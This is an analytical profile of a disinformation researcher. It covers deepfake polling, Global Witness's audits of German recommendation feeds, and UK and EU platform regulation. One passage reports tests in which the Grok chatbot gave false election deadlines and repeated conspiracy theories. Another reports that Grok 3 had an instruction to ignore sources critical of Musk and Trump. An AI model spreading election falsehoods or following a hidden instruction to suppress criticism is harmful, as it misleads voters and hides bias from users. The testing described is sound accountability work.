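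This counts only partly against *Synthetic Politics*. It weakens any forecast that generative AI would transform the 2024 elections, and it makes measures aimed only at synthetic content, such as labels, look less important. A rule about deepfakes will miss a crude edit, even if the edit deceives people just as well. Other recommendations still apply. A regulator with clear responsibility for protecting elections online would be useful whether a false story came from a model or a person, and independent research is needed to find out whether such forecasts were right.

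The disagreement is also partly about what to measure. Simon and Altay were mainly asking whether AI changes election outcomes, and they have the stronger case on that question for 2024. Judson and her colleagues were asking whether it damages the conditions that make elections fair. A woman who gives up politics after someone makes a sexual deepfake of her has suffered a democratic harm that no national result will show. Simon and Altay accept that AI carries risks, including that it may widen social inequalities, so they do not reject this part of the argument. But *Synthetic Politics* would need evidence of how often such harms happen to show that AI deserves priority over the older threats.

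### Seeing deepfakes and changing votes

The newest British figures come from an Opinium poll for Demos, conducted from 30 April to 6 May 2026, just before that year's local and devolved elections. Cooke (2026) reported in The Independent that 30% of respondents said they had seen a political deepfake and 39% were unsure. At most 31% were therefore confident that they had not. Demos called the uncertainty a "concerning lack of public confidence".

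The 30% figure reflects what people think they saw, so it misses those who believed a good deepfake and includes those who took a clumsy but genuine clip for a fake. The poll can't show which error is larger, so the true share could be above or below 30%. The 39% figure is more informative in a way, because people can report their own doubt. Widespread doubt would also help someone hoping to dismiss a real recording.

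None of this measures an effect on votes. For that, a researcher would need to find out whether people who saw a particular fake voted differently from similar people who did not. The party leader in the Slovak recording came second, and commentators have often suggested that the fake caused his defeat, but his party could have lost for many other reasons. The reassuring evidence also calls for caution, because a fake that moved a few hundred votes in one constituency could decide a close local race without being detectable in national studies.

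Public support for more action against false information in elections is clearer than the evidence of harm. Full Fact cites a 2024 Electoral Commission survey in which 76% of people thought too little was being done about the problem and 5% thought enough was being done. MPs were still examining the issue in May 2026, when the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee took evidence on modernising elections from Demos, Full Fact, CETaS and others.

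The 2024 findings are also becoming dated, because they describe that year's tools and voters who had only begun to use them. Full Fact (2026) expects the next general election to take place in conditions unlike any before it, because more people now get political information from chatbots and automated summaries, often without looking at the sources. This could inform voters as well as mislead them. In the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, government researchers found that using AI to look up political issues improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the web did.

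## Global Witness and independent work, 2024 to 2026

After Demos, Judson joined Global Witness, an international campaign group that investigates environmental and human rights abuses. By February 2025 she was a senior campaigner on digital threats there, according to a TechCrunch interview reposted in Kowatek's *Study of TikTok, X ‘For You’ feeds in Germany finds far-right political bias*. That is the only firm date for the job, but she probably started in 2024, because Seger took over CASM early that year. The Org also lists climate disinformation among the subjects she has worked on, which fits the group's environmental work.

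CASM had relied on bulk data from platforms such as Twitter, but Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X and closed its data to researchers. Investigators at Global Witness worked largely from outside the platforms, searching hashtags, opening accounts or questioning a chatbot, and recording what they saw. Before the British election of July 2024, they found ten bot-like accounts on X that had posted more than 60,000 tweets in a few weeks. The Star's *Bot-like accounts on X fuel US political conspiracies, watchdog says* (2024) describes how some such accounts moved on to American politics.

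### Grok and the 2024 elections

Grok is the chatbot on X, built by Musk's company xAI. Global Witness tested it twice in 2024. Before the British election, its investigators found political bias in the tweets Grok suggested to users, according to its *New investigation reveals political bias on X’s AI chatbot*. In August, three months before the American presidential election, they found that Grok amplified false stories and conspiracy theories. Jones gives two examples in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, the claims that the 2020 presidential election was fraudulent and that the CIA murdered John F. Kennedy.

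The Kennedy story is old and unlikely to change anyone's vote. The fraud claim matters more because it carries the risk that *Synthetic Politics* discussed under non-violence.

X changed Grok that August in response to complaints from state election officials, not Global Witness, as Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation*. After Joe Biden withdrew from the race, Grok had wrongly told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in several states. X began directing people who asked about the election to Vote.gov, an official website. That is a sensible fix for a mistake about deadlines, which officials can look up and correct, but it does little about the faults Global Witness found, since a link to voting information doesn't answer a claim about 2020.

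Both tests used a 2024 version of Grok that xAI has since replaced several times. They show that the chatbot could produce falsehoods, but not how often ordinary users received them. They are compatible with the AI Security Institute's more reassuring finding about chatbots and political knowledge, because a chatbot can inform most users and still give a conspiracy theory to someone who asks certain questions. Global Witness has continued to look for such cases, including in a December 2025 test of ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok on climate disinformation, reported in Common Dreams' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025).

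In February 2025, users discovered that Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, which showed how easily a company can change a chatbot's political answers. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed an employee who had not asked for confirmation, and xAI withdrew the instruction. Jones notes that developers and researchers had praised Musk for keeping Grok's prompts open to inspection. That openness helped here because the instruction was in plain English, so anyone could read it and object. Outsiders can't inspect a recommender system this way, because it combines many signals and they don't know how much weight each one has. In Germany that month, Global Witness was trying to find out what such systems favoured by watching what they showed.

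### What German feeds recommended

Before Germany's election on 23 February 2025, the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) was polling at around 20%, about twice its share at the previous election. Global Witness wanted to know what TikTok, X and Instagram would show someone who was interested in politics but didn't support a particular party.

The investigators opened three new accounts on each platform, using factory-reset devices so that the platforms had no past behaviour to use. Each account followed the accounts of four parties and their leaders: the conservative CDU and Friedrich Merz, the centre-left SPD and Olaf Scholz, the Greens and Robert Habeck, and the AfD and Alice Weidel. The investigators opened five posts from each of these eight accounts and watched any video for at least 30 seconds. They then went through the "For You" feeds by hand. According to Nieman Lab's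 *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025), they classified each post by whether it leaned left or right, whether it supported a particular party, and whether it came from one of the eight accounts.

Right-leaning posts made up 74% of the political content on TikTok, 72% on X and 59% on Instagram. "Right-leaning" includes the CDU, a mainstream party that went on to win the election, so these figures don't measure far-right content. Among the narrower set of posts that supported a party and came from accounts the test users did not follow, 78% on TikTok and 64% on X favoured the AfD.

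Instagram's 59% figure is hardly evidence of bias in its recommendations. Nieman Lab reports that 96% of what Instagram showed came from the eight accounts the users had chosen to follow, and half of those belonged to right-leaning parties. A feed showing only posts from these accounts would be about 50% right-leaning, or somewhat more if the CDU and AfD posted more often than the others. On TikTok, only 8% came from the eight accounts, so TikTok's system had selected almost everything the users saw.

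TikTok objected that a few test accounts did not represent regular users and could not support a conclusion about bias. X did not respond. TikTok is right that the figures can't be generalised to what Germans saw. All three accounts on each platform also had the same profile, so they can show whether the result repeats for one kind of user, but not whether it holds for others. There was still a good reason to use accounts with no history, because a real user's history makes it hard to separate what the platform favours from what the user already likes.

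The 30-second rule may also be flawed, because 30 seconds is most of a short clip but only a fraction of a long one. If AfD videos were shorter than the others, and TikTok treats a nearly finished video as a sign of interest, the test users may have seemed more interested in the AfD than the investigators intended.

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation, ran a comparable test with more varied users. Its researchers created five user profiles and scrolled with each for 30 minutes a day on TikTok and Instagram, from 17 to 21 February. They collected 1,000 videos, 431 of them about the election. Political content made up 50.7% of TikTok's recommendations and 36.6% of Instagram's. The amount varied between users, which supports TikTok's point that one type of user cannot represent the rest.

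### Judson's explanation, and the alternatives

Judson told TechCrunch that her "best inference" was that the platforms had favoured the AfD as an unintended side effect of algorithms built to drive engagement, meaning the likes, comments and viewing time that platforms sell to advertisers. She said companies had designed systems to hold people's attention, and those systems had then become places for democratic debate. She also said Global Witness did not really know why the platforms had suggested these posts, because they disclose little about how they weigh different signals or check for bias.

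Judson's caution is clearest in her comments on Musk. Musk, who has the most-followed account on X, had urged Germans to vote for the AfD and hosted a livestream with Weidel. Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab called the skew a "thumb on the scale" and thought Musk would regard it as a feature. Judson noted that Musk's posts about the AfD had drawn a lot of engagement, but said nobody knew whether X had changed its algorithm. TikTok, which Musk does not own, had a larger skew than X, which supports her caution.

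Earlier research partly supports her explanation. TechCrunch cited a 2021 internal study in which Twitter researchers found that its algorithm promoted right-leaning content more than left-leaning content. Musk did not yet own the company, so he cannot have caused that. But the researchers found the pattern in six of the seven countries they examined, and not in Germany. If both studies are right, something about the German content or the algorithm must have changed by 2025, and a general tendency of engagement algorithms doesn't explain what changed.

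A simpler possibility is that AfD supporters posted more. Global Witness compared the 78% on TikTok with the AfD's 20% in the polls, but people do not make videos in proportion to how they vote. If AfD supporters had made 78% of the party-political videos on TikTok, a system that picked from those videos at random would have shown about the same share without favouring the party. It would be better to compare each party's share of the videos uploaded with its share of the videos TikTok showed.

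University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* offers some support for this possibility. Its researchers found that the party's visibility came mainly from regular users and much less from the party itself. Global Witness's 78% also came from accounts other than the AfD's main one and Weidel's, so the two findings are consistent. But they don't rule out Judson's explanation. People may post more about the AfD because TikTok shows such videos to large audiences, in which case the algorithm is partly responsible for the supply.

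*Democracy in the feed*, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, comes closer to the right comparison. The researchers checked how many of the videos that official party accounts uploaded to TikTok and X appeared in users' feeds. They found that TikTok recommended 312 different videos from The Left, a socialist party. This figure doesn't show how often each video appeared, but it is hard to reconcile with TikTok simply suppressing the left. If recommendations depend on engagement, a left-wing party with lively videos should benefit too.

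The Left is also missing from the Global Witness test. The test users did not follow it, and the published shares cover only the AfD, CDU, SPD and Greens. On TikTok those four shares add up to 100%, so any posts supporting The Left either did not appear or were not counted. On X they add up to 102%, perhaps because some posts supported more than one party. Leaving out a party that did well on TikTok would make the AfD's share look larger.

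Together these studies make it fairly likely that the AfD had far more support on TikTok than its poll numbers suggested, and that much of it came from ordinary accounts. It is still uncertain whether TikTok's system amplified that support further. The Bertelsmann comparison covers only official accounts, which were a small part of the AfD's presence. To test Judson's inference properly, a researcher would need TikTok's data on how many posts ordinary users uploaded for each party, how many people were shown them, and how viewers reacted.

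The feeds also aren't evidence of an effect on the election result. The AfD won 20.8% of the vote, close to what polls had predicted before the study came out. Months of recommendations could have helped the party reach that level of support, but a test in the last weeks of a campaign can't detect this.

Judson asked the European Commission to investigate, and Global Witness gave its results to the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act. The Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and allows fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The Commission already had investigations open into all three companies, but had taken no enforcement action over elections. Judson pointed out that the Act relied on platforms to report their own risks, and expected the first batch of reports to be the least revealing. Article 40 of the Act was supposed to give approved researchers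 access to data that platforms do not publish, but in February 2025 the Commission had not yet adopted the necessary rules. It adopted them that July. Britain had no working equivalent, although Judson had been asking for one since the debates on the Online Safety Bill.

### Meta, Ofcom and AI companies

Judson also commented on technology policy on the social network Bluesky, where she describes her views as her own. In late November 2024 she read through the platforms' first risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. Two days later she warned against "being distracted" by a new Instagram option that lets users reset their recommendations, which Ofcom had welcomed. The German test later supported her warning, because its accounts were new, which is roughly what a reset gives a user, and they still received heavily skewed feeds on TikTok and X.

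On 16 December 2024 Ofcom published its first rules under the Online Safety Act, on illegal content. Judson wrote in her post that the duties were now in force. This was slightly early, because platforms had until March 2025 to assess their risks before the main safety duties applied. She mostly criticised the Act. She was disappointed that it tied these risk assessments to illegal content alone, and she doubted that platforms could identify many of the priority offences at scale. That doubt is a practical version of her earlier objection to regulating by category of content. Whether a post is illegal can depend on the sender's intention or on a conversation elsewhere, and a moderator reviewing thousands of posts will seldom know either.

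She also thought the Act had missed an opportunity to put rights at its centre, because Ofcom's guidance suggested that preventing harm might take precedence over them. But she was glad that Ofcom had reaffirmed platforms' right to moderate, and noted that it treated moderation as part of a platform's own freedom of expression, as some American courts had done. That argument could work against some of her other aims, because a platform could also claim that leaving posts up or promoting one party's videos is a form of expression.

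Three weeks later, on 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content and end its third-party fact-checking programme, beginning in the United States. It would instead use Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections. Meta called its announcement "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", and Judson began her thread with "more speech and a whole bunch of mistakes". She objected that the company was treating any consequence for a post, even an "intrusive" label, as censorship. She was right about labels, which add information and leave the post up. But Meta had also been showing fact-checked posts to fewer people, which does restrict speech.

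Judson accepted that Meta might be enforcing its rules too heavily, but called it "a stretch" to conclude that the company should scrap them. This was consistent with her 2022 evidence to MPs on the over-moderation of LGBT and Black users. She wanted platforms to make fewer such errors while keeping protections for the same groups. The next day she discussed Meta's revised policy on hateful conduct, which allowed users to allege that people were mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. She called the specific exceptions "crushing reading", and said other cuts to the policy made it easier to demonise protected groups. Such an exception is hard to explain as a way to reduce mistakes, because moderators can apply a ban on the insult at least as easily as a rule permitting it.

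Judson's main comment on AI companies in these posts came on 14 January 2025, when she wrote that in return for "guaranteed access to data and energy" the companies should have to demonstrate high standards, both in how they develop AI and in what they produce. She was probably responding to the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published the day before, which promised new zones for data centres and a national library of public data. She did not say what the standards should contain or who would check them. Her point about bargaining is still reasonable, because a government can set conditions most easily before it has handed over the land, power and data.

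### Independent work

Judson later left Global Witness. The Org describes her as an independent technology policy specialist who works with civil society initiatives on LGBT+ data rights and online safety and writes about disinformation. It doesn't name the initiatives. Her work on data rights and online safety follows from her work at Demos on personal data and anonymity.

The same profile, which is undated, gives her title as "Senior Fellow". This may refer to Demos, but the profile text mentions no fellowship and describes her time at Demos in the past tense. The site's chart for Demos also includes staff of the unrelated American organisation, so the title needs better confirmation. In the available copy of her Bluesky feed, her own most recent post is from 30 January 2025. The latest entry, from 22 July 2025, is a repost of someone else's thread about the British government's new agreement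 with OpenAI.
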